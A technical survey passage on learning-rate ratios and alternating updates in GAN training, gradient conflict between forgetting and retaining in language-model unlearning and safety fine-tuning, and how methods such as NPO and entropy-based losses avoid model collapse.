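The second condition for a Nash equilibrium is that x is at a minimum when y is held fixed. For a minmax equilibrium, x must be at a minimum when y readjusts to its best response after every move of x. Every strict local Nash equilibrium is also a strict local minmax equilibrium, but not the other way around.

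Let τ be y's learning rate divided by x's. Fiez and Ratliff prove that, leaving aside degenerate cases, a point is a strict local minmax equilibrium if and only if it attracts training at every τ above some finite threshold τ*. Here, attracting training means that training with small steps converges to the point when it starts nearby. Earlier work had proved this result only for infinite τ. Strict local Nash equilibria are stable at every τ. Some points that are neither kind of equilibrium can attract training when the learning rates are equal, but each becomes unstable above some finite τ.

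One of their examples, with the sign of y flipped, is the game

```
f(x, y) = −x²/2 + xy − y²/4
```

For a given x, the best y is 2x, and f(x, 2x) = x²/2, which is lowest at x = 0. The point (0, 0) is therefore a minmax equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because with y held at 0 the function is −x²/2, and x can lower it by moving away. With infinitely small steps, the two players move according to

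```
dx/dt = x − y
dy/dt = τ (x − y/2)

M = [ 1    −1  ]      trace = 1 − τ/2
    [ τ   −τ/2 ]      determinant = τ/2
```

Both eigenvalues of a two-by-two matrix have negative real parts exactly when its trace is negative and its determinant is positive, which here requires τ > 2. At equal learning rates, the eigenvalues are about 0.25 ± 0.66i and the point spirals outward. At τ = 2, they are ±i and the point circles. At τ = 4, they are about −0.5 ± 1.32i and the point spirals inward. Simultaneous steps of finite size also converge at τ = 4 if x's learning rate is below 0.5.

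If y lags behind, x moves away from 0 because f curves downward in x. If y follows quickly enough to stay near 2x, f rises as x leaves 0, and x's gradient moves it back toward 0.

Both slopes are zero only at (0, 0), whatever the learning-rate ratio τ, so τ affects whether training converges to that equilibrium but not where the equilibrium is. When a game has several equilibria, τ can also affect which one a run reaches. Fiez and Ratliff simulated such a game starting from (−10, −2). With equal learning rates, training ended at (10.57, −8.95). With higher ratios, it ended at (−11.03, −11.03), which is much closer to the start.

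They then trained GANs on CIFAR-10 and CelebA with the generator's initial learning rate fixed at 0.0001 and the discriminator's set to 1, 2, 4 or 8 times that. They ran each setting three times, with a strong or weak penalty on the discriminator's slope. The scores below are mean FIDs after 150,000 updates, computed with a running average of the generator's weights.

| Images and penalty | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2 | Ratio 4 | Ratio 8 |
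|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, strong | 26.29 | 22.36 | 21.62 | 22.52 |
| CIFAR-10, weak | 24.60 | 21.05 | 19.49 | 20.27 |
| CelebA, strong | 7.07 | 6.05 | 5.93 | 6.43 |
| CelebA, weak | 7.01 | 5.86 | 5.59 | 5.70 |

A ratio of 4 was best in every row, though a ratio of 2 already gave most of the gain. The gains probably come from faster convergence rather than from crossing a stability threshold, because Fiez and Ratliff prove that, under common assumptions about GANs, the penalty makes the equilibrium stable at every ratio.

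The tiny GAN with a penalty also converged faster at a ratio of 8 than at 16, even though its path at 8 still circled somewhat. At high ratios, the slow player limits the overall speed.

However, the sweep kept the generator's learning rate fixed, so a higher ratio always meant a higher discriminator rate. A rate of 0.0001 may have been too low for the discriminator, whatever the ratio. A run with both rates at 0.0004 would have separated the two effects.

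### Simultaneous or alternating steps

In the game xy, taking turns prevents the outward spiral. In games that do converge, it can also make convergence much faster. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization*, study games in which f curves upward in x and downward in y everywhere. Let μ be the smallest such curvature and L the largest, counting the coupling between the players as well. The condition number is κ = L/μ. Near the equilibrium, each step multiplies the error by at most roughly

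```
simultaneous, η = μ/(2L²):   1 − 1/(4κ²)
alternating,  η = 1/(2L):    1 − 1/(2κ)
```

For κ = 100, halving the error takes up to about 28,000 simultaneous steps or 140 alternating ones. Simultaneous updates need more steps because rotation limits them to a very small learning rate, by the eigenvalue limit above, while alternating updates stay stable at a much larger one.

Zhang and colleagues' rates apply only near the equilibrium. Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, prove rates that hold from any starting point. They use separate condition numbers, κ_x and κ_y for the players' own curvatures and κ_xy for the strength of the coupling. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the numbers of steps are

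```
simultaneous:  κ_x + κ_y + κ_xy²
alternating:   κ_x + κ_y + κ_xy (√κ_x + √κ_y)
```

If all three condition numbers are 100, the expression is 10,200 for simultaneous updates and 2,200 for alternating updates. If the coupling is weak, with κ_xy = 1 and the other two still at 100, the values are 201 and 220, so alternating has no meaningful advantage. This global guarantee for alternating updates is weaker than the local one, since it grows as κ^1.5 instead of κ when all three numbers equal κ.

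The simultaneous figure is also a lower bound, because Lee and colleagues construct a six-variable game in which no pair of constant learning rates does better. So in the worst case, tuning the ratio of the learning rates can't make up for simultaneous updates.

Neural networks don't satisfy these curvature conditions, and neither does the worked example above, where f curves downward in x. Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, avoid the conditions by using backward error analysis, the method Dherin later applied to two losses on shared weights. Discretization drift is the difference between the smooth path of infinitely small steps and the path that finite steps take. Let g_D and g_G be the gradients of f with respect to the discriminator's and generator's weights, and η_D and η_G their learning rates. With one update each and the discriminator going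 first, the players behave as if they were descending

```
discriminator, either way:  −f + (η_D/4) ‖g_D‖² − (η_D/4) ‖g_G‖²

generator, simultaneous:     f + (η_G/4) ‖g_G‖² − (η_G/4) ‖g_D‖²
generator, alternating:      f + (η_G/4) ‖g_G‖² + ((2η_D − η_G)/4) ‖g_D‖²
```

The terms with minus signs push each player to make the other's gradient larger, which can destabilize training. Alternating updates weaken this term in the generator's loss and reverse its sign once η_D is more than half of η_G. The original equilibria stay where they are, as they do when the learning-rate ratio changes.

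The extra terms can be checked on the game xy, with x as the generator and both players using learning rate η. Under simultaneous updates, they push x outward at a rate of ηx/2 and y outward at ηy/2, which matches the game's outward spiral. Under alternating updates, they push x inward and y outward, and the two effects cancel over each cycle.

Rosca and colleagues tested the analysis on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD. Alternating updates produced clearly better images than simultaneous ones. Discriminator-to-generator learning rate ratios above 0.5 worked best with alternating updates, as predicted, but had no advantage with simultaneous ones. These results are from the best 10% of runs in each setting.

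The benefit of alternating updates depends on the losses. In one study, alternation made little difference with a generator loss that practitioners often prefer because its gradient stays large even when the discriminator easily distinguishes generated samples from real ones. Zhang and colleagues trained a GAN with a different loss and found that alternating updates converged faster with both SGD and AMSGrad, a variant of Adam. The final FID was better with SGD and about the same with AMSGrad.

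### Why Adam helps GANs

Most GAN training uses Adam or a similar optimizer, which these theorems mostly don't cover. Jelassi, Dobre and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting adaptive methods in GANs*, split Adam's update into its length and its direction. Training with Adam's length and SGD's direction produced images about as good as Adam's, while training with SGD's length and Adam's direction diverged after a single update. For some GAN designs, rescaling every SGD step to a fixed length set by the learning rate was enough to get similar results.

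They explain this with a simplified GAN and data that contain just two patterns. Under ordinary SGD, one network learns much faster than the other at any pair of learning rates that avoids divergence, so the generator produces a single blend of the two patterns. When both networks take steps of fixed length at similar rates, they learn at a similar speed, and the generator learns each pattern soon after the discriminator does.

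In the same paper, Jelassi and colleagues question whether convergence is the right goal. They trained a DCGAN on CIFAR-10 with Adam at many ratios of discriminator to generator learning rate. The best images came from ratios between 0.1 and 1, and those runs never converged. Much higher ratios brought training closer to an equilibrium, as the theory predicts, but the images got worse.

Fiez and Ratliff got their best results with a ratio of 4, but they used a different network design and optimizer, and a slope penalty. The best ratio evidently depends on the setup, so a value tuned on one GAN is at most a starting point for another.

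### What carries over to safety training

Heusel and colleagues' fourth assumption concerns whether a second set of weights settles while the first stays fixed. It cannot be stated for forget-and-retain training, which has only one set of weights.

The learning-rate ratio also has a different effect when the objectives share weights. In the two-player example, raising the ratio past 2 stabilizes the equilibrium at (0, 0) without moving it. With shared weights and plain gradient descent, the ratio acts as a loss weight. Copying a fast-and-slow recipe from GANs into unlearning therefore changes the objective, and a very high retain rate leaves the forget loss almost no influence on where training ends.

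The arguments for alternation don't transfer directly either. They depend on rotation and on each player's tendency to increase the other's gradient, and joint gradient descent on shared weights has neither. Rosca and colleagues also tested a cooperative case, in which two halves of one network trained on the same loss. Updating the halves in turn led to larger gradients and less stable training than updating them together.

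In a GAN, each weight receives gradients from only one player's loss, so Adam's running averages never mix gradients from the two losses, even if one optimizer updates both networks. When forgetting and retaining train the same weights, the averages do mix them unless the developer keeps separate averages for each loss. Separate averages might balance forgetting and retaining much as Adam balances a GAN's two networks, but Jelassi and colleagues' results are not evidence for this, because their two networks share no weights.

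The two-player theory fits safety methods that have a second set of variables, such as the weights of an attacker network or a constraint multiplier. The multiplier enters its loss linearly, as y does in xy, and can oscillate for a similar reason. Even for these methods, the theory doesn't give a usable value for the ratio of learning rates. Fiez and Ratliff compute τ* from a matrix whose number of rows is the product of the two players' weight counts. If a model and an attacker have a billion weights each, the matrix has 10¹⁸ rows, so developers have to find a workable ratio by trial and error.

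## Measurements: how often the gradients conflict, and whether it matters

Researchers usually measure gradient conflict by the cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

```
cos = (g_f · g_r) / (‖g_f‖ ‖g_r‖)
```

The cosine between two gradients is −1 when they point in opposite directions, 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they point the same way. In most reported unlearning runs on language models, the cosine is negative on average, but its size varies widely, and more conflict doesn't always accompany more damage.

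### Forgetting against retaining

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, trained Zephyr-7B to forget WMDP's cybersecurity texts, with Wikipedia text as the retain data. They averaged cosine similarities over 100 steps for three ways of combining the forget and retain gradients. Joint updating simply adds the two gradients. Gradient projection, in their version, changes only the forget gradient. Their own method, SAGO, uses the forget gradient for weights where the two gradients have the same sign and the retain gradient for the others.

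| Method | Forget and retain | Combined and forget | Combined and retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | −0.40 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Gradient projection | −0.52 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| SAGO | −0.35 | 0.17 | 0.57 |

The two losses conflicted in all three runs. But the plain sum of their gradients had a positive average cosine with each gradient, so a typical small step against the sum would lower both losses on the current batch. The run with the most conflict did not damage the model most. The model trained with gradient projection ended at 58.5% on MMLU, compared with 55.6% for the plain sum, though it forgot slightly less.

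Damage depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as the angle. A small step against the plain sum raises the retain loss when

```
−cos > ‖g_r‖ / ‖g_f‖
```

At a cosine of −0.40, the forget gradient has to be more than 2.5 times as long as the retain gradient. An earlier paper, *DualOptim* (Zhong and colleagues, 2025), measured the lengths while ResNet-18 unlearned a random tenth of CIFAR-10. With SGD, the forget gradients were far longer than the retain gradients and varied much more. This is expected with a flipped loss, because its gradients grow as the network gets more of the forget photographs wrong.

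Reisizadeh, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *BLUR*, combine angle and length in two alignment values:

```
u = g_f + λ g_r
A_f = (g_f · u) / ‖g_f‖²
A_r = (g_r · u) / ‖g_r‖²
```

A positive value means a small step against u lowers that loss. For the two-weight example with gradients (3, 1) and (−1, 2) and λ = 1, A_f is 0.9 and A_r is 0.8. If the forget gradient is ten times as long, A_f becomes 0.99 and A_r becomes −1.

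Reisizadeh and colleagues tracked these values while Llama-2-7B unlearned news articles from the MUSE benchmark. They used NPO, a forget loss with a lower bound, and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The cosine was negative at most steps, and the update kept switching between favoring one loss and the other. Weights λ of 0.5, 1.5 and 2 gave similar results. *CURE* (Chen, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) reports the same switching early in training, when a movie-recommending version of Llama-2-7B unlearned some users' data from MovieLens-1M.

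Reisizadeh and colleagues take the switching as evidence that a fixed weight cannot set priorities properly. But with λ = 1, the two values are

```
A_f = 1 + (g_f · g_r) / ‖g_f‖²
A_r = 1 + (g_f · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²
```

When the gradients conflict, the shorter one always has the lower value. A switch may therefore mean only that the other gradient is now the longer one, which could happen because batches are random.

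Zhong and colleagues saw the angle between the two gradients swing widely in Phi-1.5 on TOFU, even after smoothing both gradients with a running average (β = 0.9). The swings appeared both when the model was trained to give replies such as "I don't know" and when it was trained only to unlearn the original answers. With separate optimizer state, the momentum terms for the two losses were nearly perpendicular. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the gradients don't always conflict, especially late in training. With shared state, the momentum terms were very similar, but that is because both losses feed the same average.

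### Safety against a user's task

Companies that let customers fine-tune a model have a different pair of objectives, the customer's task and continued refusal of harmful requests. In *SafeGrad*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how the conflict between these objectives depends on the share of harmful examples in the customer's data. By default, they trained Gemma-3-4B-IT for 1,000 steps on 1,000 examples. The harmless examples came from SST2, a set of movie-review sentences labeled by sentiment.

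| Harmful share of the data | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of task and safety gradients | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

With 25% harmful data, the cosine stayed below zero throughout training. The value of −0.16 for fully harmful data is surprisingly close to zero, given that this data trains the model to answer the kind of request that the safety loss trains it to refuse.

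*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) found conflict "in a large fraction" of steps when fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on SST2, although this task data contained no harmful examples. Training ran for ten passes through 2,000 examples. The result is compatible with the 0.02 in the table, since a cosine that fluctuates around 0.02 is negative at many steps. The safety loss was also stricter, because it required the model to refuse even with the neurons most associated with harmful prompts switched off.

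### Noise, averages and layers

Random batches make conflict look weaker than it is. Each measured gradient is the true gradient plus noise. If the noise in the two gradients is independent, it cancels out of the average inner product but makes both gradients longer. Let r_f and r_r be the average squared length of the noise divided by the squared length of the true gradient, for each loss. Then

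```
measured cos ≈ true cos / √( (1 + r_f)(1 + r_r) )
```

If the noise has ten times the energy of the signal in both gradients, the divisor is 11 and a true cosine of −0.8 is measured as about −0.07. Yi and colleagues used batches of ten examples, so the true conflict on harmful data could be much stronger than the −0.16 they measured. Xiao and colleagues measured −0.40, and since a true cosine cannot be below −1, the divisor there was at most about 2.5.

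Smoothing removes much of this effect. A running average with β = 0.9 reduces the energy of independent noise to a nineteenth, so if the true gradients held steady, the same true cosine of −0.8 would be measured as about −0.52. Noise of that size would not explain why the momentum terms in Phi-1.5 were nearly perpendicular. A conflict that lasted only a few steps at a time could explain it, because smoothing would largely average out the conflict.

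Counts of conflicting steps are also unreliable, because noise alone makes about half of the steps look like conflict when the true gradients are perpendicular. A developer can correct for noise by drawing two independent batches for each loss and computing the gradient on each batch. The inner product of the two gradients estimates the squared length of that loss's true gradient, because the noise cancels on average.

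Noise may be one reason why results for image networks differ so much. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) compared the gradients of the ordinary loss on forget and retain examples, and found a cosine of 0.990 in a small convolutional network and 0.999 in a ResNet. Flipping the sign of the forget loss would make these gradients almost perfectly opposed. By contrast, Zhong and colleagues found little correlation between batch gradients in their ResNet-18. The stage of training probably matters too. The two high cosines were measured before grokking, an improvement in generalization that comes long after a network has fitted its training data, and the cosines were lower after grokking.

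Averaging over many steps can also hide damage to the retain loss. Suppose that at half of the steps the cosine is −0.8 and the forget gradient is three times as long as the retain gradient, while at the other half the cosine is 0 and the lengths are equal. The average cosine is −0.40 and the average length ratio is 2, which is below the 2.5 needed for damage at that cosine. But in units of η‖g_r‖², the retain loss rises by 1.4 at the first kind of step and falls by 1 at the second.

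A cosine computed over the whole model can hide conflict in individual layers. If the gradients' inner product is 5 in one layer and −4 in another, the total is 1 and the overall cosine is positive. *AIM* (2026) measured each layer separately at the first update when training LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that handles images and text, to forget 15% of a benchmark. The average cosine across layers was about −0.12, with stronger conflict in the later layers of the encoder.

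Conflict in one layer doesn't necessarily do harm, because the effect of a small step on the retain loss depends on the total across layers. Still, a training method that removed the −4 and kept the 5 would help the retain loss more. Xiao and colleagues preserved slightly more of the model's MMLU score when they projected gradients separately in each module than when they projected them for the whole model at once.

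### Does conflict predict the damage?

*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) argues that, for individual small steps, the inner product of the gradients determines the minimum drop in retained performance for a given amount of forgetting. Two experiments tested whether conflict measured before fine-tuning predicts the damage after a whole run.

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, scored each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. They computed gradients on 500 harmful prompts and 500 MMLU questions, then switched off each head to see how much refusals and MMLU accuracy changed. The score multiplies two factors:

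```
conflict    = (1 − cos) / 2
sensitivity = exp(MMLU effect − refusal effect)
```

Both effects are percentile ranks between 0 and 1. Cai and colleagues then trained only a quarter of the heads on 10,000 safety examples, using the same recipe each time. The table gives average scores on four tests of general ability.

| Model | Before training | High-score heads | Random heads | Low-score heads |
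|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.1 | 56.0 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.9 | 54.8 | 70.5 | 73.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.5 | 19.3 | 30.9 | 32.5 |

Training the low-score heads did the least damage in all three models. In Llama and Qwen it also produced slightly better safety scores than training the high-score heads, but in Mistral the safety score was five points lower.

The score predicts damage, but the conflict factor may contribute little to that prediction. The sensitivity factor can vary from 0.37 to 2.72. If the cosines of individual heads lie between −0.2 and 0.2, the conflict factor varies only from 0.4 to 0.6, and the ranking depends mostly on sensitivity. Cai and colleagues call conflict necessary but not sufficient for damage, because a head with conflicting gradients may have little effect on what the model does.

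Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested conflict more directly. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They chose the examples either at random or by one of two methods meant to limit conflict with safety. The first method took the examples whose gradients were least similar to gradients from openly harmful training data, and the second was a procedure from earlier research. Each run updated all the model's weights for 25 steps.

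They measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. It was 6.2% for the standard model before fine-tuning and 0% for two versions with extra refusal training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. Afterward it was much higher in every case:

| Starting model | Random examples | Low conflict, first method | Low conflict, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 52.7% | 66.7% |
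| Extra training, 256 examples | 83.0% | 54.2% | 61.8% |
| Extra training, 10,000 examples | 63.4% | 54.6% | 70.6% |

Choosing low-conflict examples reduced the damage in five of the six comparisons and increased it in one. Even with the first method, which was more effective, 65% to 86% of the rise in attack success remained. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how much safety is lost but is not necessary for the loss. In other runs on 100 Alpaca examples, they got 75.4%, 85.7% and 59.6% for the same three models, so differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the three reductions of more than 20 points are probably real.

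Examples with low conflict at the start may still come into conflict with safety later. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, show how in a theoretical analysis. They assume that the model starts at an optimum for safety and that safety is sensitive to movement in only a few directions. The task gradient initially has almost no component in those directions, but the curvature of the task loss bends the path of training toward them. If this gives the weights an acceleration γ in a direction where the safety loss has curvature k, then after a short training time t

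```
displacement ≈ γ t² / 2
damage       ≈ ½ k (γ t² / 2)²  =  k γ² t⁴ / 8
```

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. At an exact optimum the safety gradient is zero, so the starting cosine is undefined and a measured value would reflect only batch noise.

Guo and colleagues also found that, after fine-tuning on 100 examples, the sharpest curvature for refusals in one part of the last layer was 11.2 times as high as before, compared with 1.2 times for answers to science questions. They compared the model only before and after fine-tuning, so the sharper curvature could be a result of the changes that weakened refusals rather than their cause.

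Limiting how the weights could change made a larger difference than choosing low-conflict examples. Guo and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. The attack success rates of the three models were 2.4%, 24.5% and 11.0% after 100 Alpaca examples, and 44.8%, 58.8% and 31.2% after 5,000. The LoRA runs also used a different learning rate and batch size, so the restriction on the weights may not account for the whole difference.

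## Experiments on collapse in language-model unlearning

Descending the sign-flipped training loss is the same as ascending the original loss, so researchers call this way of unlearning gradient ascent. For a forget example with prompt x and answer y, the flipped loss is

```
L_f(θ) = log p_θ(y | x)
```

As the probability of the answer goes to zero, this loss goes to minus infinity, so it has no minimum.

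Gradient ascent pushes hardest against an answer after the model has stopped giving it. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the token to be forgotten has probability p, the gradient of log p with respect to that token's logit is 1 − p. This gradient shrinks in ordinary training, where p rises toward 1, but approaches 1 in gradient ascent, where p falls toward 0. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that the model can lower p either by lowering that token's logit or by raising the logits of other tokens. The loss does not specify which other tokens should become more likely, and the model often produces gibberish as a result.

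Adding a retain loss does not always create a minimum. A model that gives all 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary roughly equal probability has a retain loss of about log 32,000 ≈ 10.4 per token, which is very high but finite, while the forget loss can fall without limit. If the model can push the probability of the forget answers toward zero while the retain loss stays finite, the weighted sum has no minimum at any positive weights, and a ruined model can have a lower total loss than a useful one.

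A minimum can exist when the two datasets overlap enough that suppressing the forget answers also raises the retain loss without limit. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) describes gradient difference, which is gradient ascent plus a retain loss, as settling at a point on the edge of a cliff. Without the retain loss, the loss on the retain data exploded within tens of steps and utility ended at 0.000.

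If training has no end point, the result depends on when the developer stops it, so the stopping time is in effect a hyperparameter, even if nobody lists it as one.

### The experiments that named the failure

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) called this failure catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization* and tracked it on TOFU. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to forget 2, 10 or 20 of TOFU's 200 invented authors. They used AdamW for ten passes through the forget data, with a peak learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 32.

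The experiments measured forgetting by forget quality, the p-value of a statistical test that compares the unlearned model with a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. A value above 0.05 counted as meaningful forgetting. Forgetting too much also lowers the score, because a model that assigns almost no probability to the true answers differs from the retrained model as clearly as one that still remembers them.

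Training the model to forget ten authors by gradient ascent alone quickly reduced its utility to zero. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell too. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, a measure of how far the output probabilities had moved, grew extremely fast, and the model's answers became gibberish.

When the model had to forget two authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step, with or without a retain loss, and then declined sharply. When it had to forget 10 or 20, forget quality never reached 0.05. Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that would predict when to stop on a new task.

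The main comparison shows each method at the epoch where its forget quality was highest, which helps gradient ascent because its forget quality peaks only briefly. Developers could not use this stopping rule in practice, because computing forget quality requires the retrained model, and unlearning is meant to avoid that retraining.

### Negative preference optimization

The alternative that Zhang and colleagues proposed, negative preference optimization (NPO), comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a way to train on pairs of answers where people preferred one over the other. DPO rewards the model for raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the original model. In unlearning, the forget answer plays the role of the rejected answer and there is no preferred one. Let r be the current probability of the forget answer divided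 by its original probability, and σ the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Dropping the preferred answer from the DPO loss (and doubling the result) leaves

```
L_NPO = −(2/β) log σ(−β log r) = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)
```

The setting β controls how soon the loss flattens and has nothing to do with the β of momentum. The loss is never below zero. Differentiating with respect to log r gives 2r^β/(1 + r^β), so the gradient is

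```
∇L_NPO = W ∇log p_θ(y | x),    W = 2 r^β / (1 + r^β)
```

This is the gradient used in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight W. At the start, r = 1 and W = 1, so NPO and gradient ascent take the same first step. As the model forgets the answer, r and W fall toward zero. In the limit as β approaches zero, W stays at 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

W falls slowly at β = 0.1, a common setting. When the answer is a thousand times less likely than at the start, W is still 0.67. At r = 10⁻¹⁰, r^β is 0.1 and W is about 0.18. Because r is a ratio of probabilities for the whole answer, even a value this small can reflect a modest change per token. For a 50-token answer, it means that the probability of each token has fallen by only 37% on average.

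Zhang and colleagues prove how quickly the two methods diverge in logistic regression with two classes. They assume plain gradient descent, no more forget examples than input dimensions, and inputs that are nearly perpendicular to each other. After t steps on n forget examples, the distance from the starting weights, measured by its effect on the forget inputs, grows as

```
gradient ascent:  η t / √n
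NPO:              √n · log(1 + C η t / n)
```

up to constant factors, where C is also a constant. The distance grows linearly under gradient ascent and logarithmically under NPO. Both keep growing forever, which Zhang and colleagues consider perhaps unavoidable when the aim is to reverse earlier training.

For a rough calculation on a single example, suppose each step of gradient ascent lowers log p by 0.1, and each step of NPO with β = 0.1 lowers it by 0.1 times W. Gradient ascent then reaches r = 10⁻¹⁰ after about 230 steps and NPO after about 565. To reach r = 10⁻⁴⁰, gradient ascent needs about 920 steps and NPO about 500,000. NPO therefore slows forgetting only a little at first but almost stops it later.

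The theorem does not cover AdamW, which Zhang and colleagues used on the language model. Adam divides its updates by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, so in a very long run it would cancel much of the effect of a uniform fall in W. Their runs took only about 125 steps for 20 authors. With β₂ = 0.999, that average still gives the large early gradients nearly full weight, so steps do shrink as W falls.

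NPO's forget quality on TOFU rose and then held steady, and the KL divergence on the forget data leveled off. When the model had to forget 10 authors, only the NPO variants exceeded a forget quality of 0.05. With 20 authors, only NPO plus a retain loss exceeded 0.05 while preserving most of the model's utility. After Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the retain loss to 5 and 12, NPO plus a retain loss exceeded 0.05 even when the model had to forget 50% and 90% of the authors, and utility stayed above 0.55.

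The two losses did not always compete in these runs. When Zhang and colleagues trained a model to forget 20 authors, raising the retain weight from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and utility. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent wrong answers, much as the retrained model does. Raising the weight to 5 reduced forgetting.

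### What the lower bound leaves unsolved

If the forget loss is bounded below, so is its weighted sum with the retain loss. NPO's weight W on the forget gradient shrinks during unlearning, so even a small gradient from the retain loss can eventually balance the forget gradient. But W depends only on the probability of the forget answer, so NPO does not slow down if unlearning damages everything else before that probability falls.

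*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) reports large losses of this kind. When the researchers used NPO to make a model forget ten TOFU authors, utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11 over ten passes. They also trained Llama-2-7B to forget the news articles and Harry Potter books in MUSE. The table gives scores for knowledge that the models should have kept. Before unlearning, these scores were 54.6 for news and 69.4 for books.

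| Forget loss | News, no retain loss | News, with retain loss | Books, no retain loss | Books, with retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 3.7 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 42.4 | 0.0 | 10.6 |
| SimNPO | 0.0 | 45.8 | 1.2 | 52.7 |
| Logit loss of Zhou and colleagues | 0.0 | 43.7 | 0.0 | 40.2 |

SimNPO is a variant of NPO that averages over the length of the answer and does not compare the model with the original. Without a retain loss, all four methods destroyed nearly all the knowledge the model should have kept. With a retain loss, the three newer losses preserved much more of it than gradient ascent did, but on the news articles the models also forgot less. Knowledge of the articles to be forgotten scored 63.7 before unlearning and 31.7 in a model retrained without them. It still scored 45.0 after NPO and 53.0 after SimNPO, but 21.2 after gradient ascent.

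### Changing what the forget loss acts on

The damage remains partly because the forget loss penalizes every word of an answer, including words the model needs elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues used another language model to mark the words that carry the unwanted information. Applying NPO to those words alone still reduced the model's utility by 74%. Adding an ordinary training loss on the other words slowed the decline.

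They then replaced probabilities with logits, because a softmax probability can fall when other tokens' logits rise. Their loss averages over the m unwanted tokens in an answer, where z_i⁰ is the original logit of token i and z_i the current one:

```
L = −(2/β) log σ( β · (1/m) Σ (z_i⁰ − z_i) )
```

The loss penalizes only the logits of the unwanted tokens, and its averaging keeps long answers from weighing more than short ones. Lowering one logit changes shared weights, which can alter other logits, so the loss does not guarantee that the rest of the model stays intact.

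Entropy-based losses train a model to be uncertain rather than to give one answer a low probability. The entropy H of the next-token distribution is highest, at log V, when all V tokens are equally likely. *BLADE* (2026) penalizes entropy only while it is below a chosen fraction τ of that maximum. Its loss lies between 0 and τ log V, and its gradient is exactly zero once H reaches τ log V, whereas NPO's gradient never reaches zero. For example, with V = 32,000 and τ = 0.5, BLADE's gradient becomes zero when the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 179 tokens.

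Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters*, argue that full uncertainty over the vocabulary is unnecessary. They take the K tokens that the original model rates highest at a position and pull their logits toward a common value c:

```
L = (1/K) Σ (z_i − c)²
```

One loss applies only to the first three tokens of each sensitive phrase, since a model that cannot start the phrase will rarely finish it. Another loss keeps predictions for ordinary words close to the original. When Llama-2-7B was trained to forget ten TOFU authors with K = 5,000, its utility fell only slightly, from 0.628 to 0.624. It fell to 0.592 with NPO and to 0.358 with gradient difference.

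Forget quality, which is a p-value, was 0.71 for the new method and 0.63 for NPO. The test found no clear difference from the retrained model in either case, so the higher value is not evidence that the new method forgets better.

With K = 1, utility collapsed to about 0.0001, even though a squared loss cannot fall below zero. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to probability moving to synonyms when the loss suppresses only the top token. That may not be the whole reason, because the logit loss of Zhou and colleagues also targets one token at each position, yet it left a utility of 0.586 in the same comparison. The K = 1 test covered the full answer instead of the first few sensitive tokens, which may have contributed to the collapse.

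### Memorizing first, then moving the opposite way

In 2026, researchers proposed a method that avoids gradient ascent altogether. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, first train the model to memorize the forget data even better, with a penalty that keeps its predictions on the retain data close to the original. They then start from the original weights and move in the opposite direction:

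```
θ_forget = θ_original + α (θ_original − θ_memorized)
```

The strength α sets how far the weights move. If memorization were a single plain gradient step on the forget data, the result would equal one step of gradient ascent with α times the learning rate. Over many steps, the two methods give different results, because the memorization gradient shrinks as the model fits the forget data and the memorized weights stabilize, while gradient ascent keeps changing the weights.

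Huang and colleagues tested five strengths on the MUSE news articles with Llama-2-7B. The original model scored 63.9 on knowledge to forget and 55.2 on knowledge to keep, and a retrained model scored 33.1 and 55.0.

| Strength α | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge to forget | 38.6 | 29.4 | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Knowledge to keep | 56.2 | 55.6 | 55.2 | 54.9 | 49.5 |

At α = 4, the default, the method removed nearly all of the unwanted knowledge and almost none of the rest. But if the goal is to imitate the retrained model, α = 1 comes closest on these two scores, and α = 4 removes far too much. A developer still has to choose α, but can try several values in seconds after one training run because extrapolating requires no further training.

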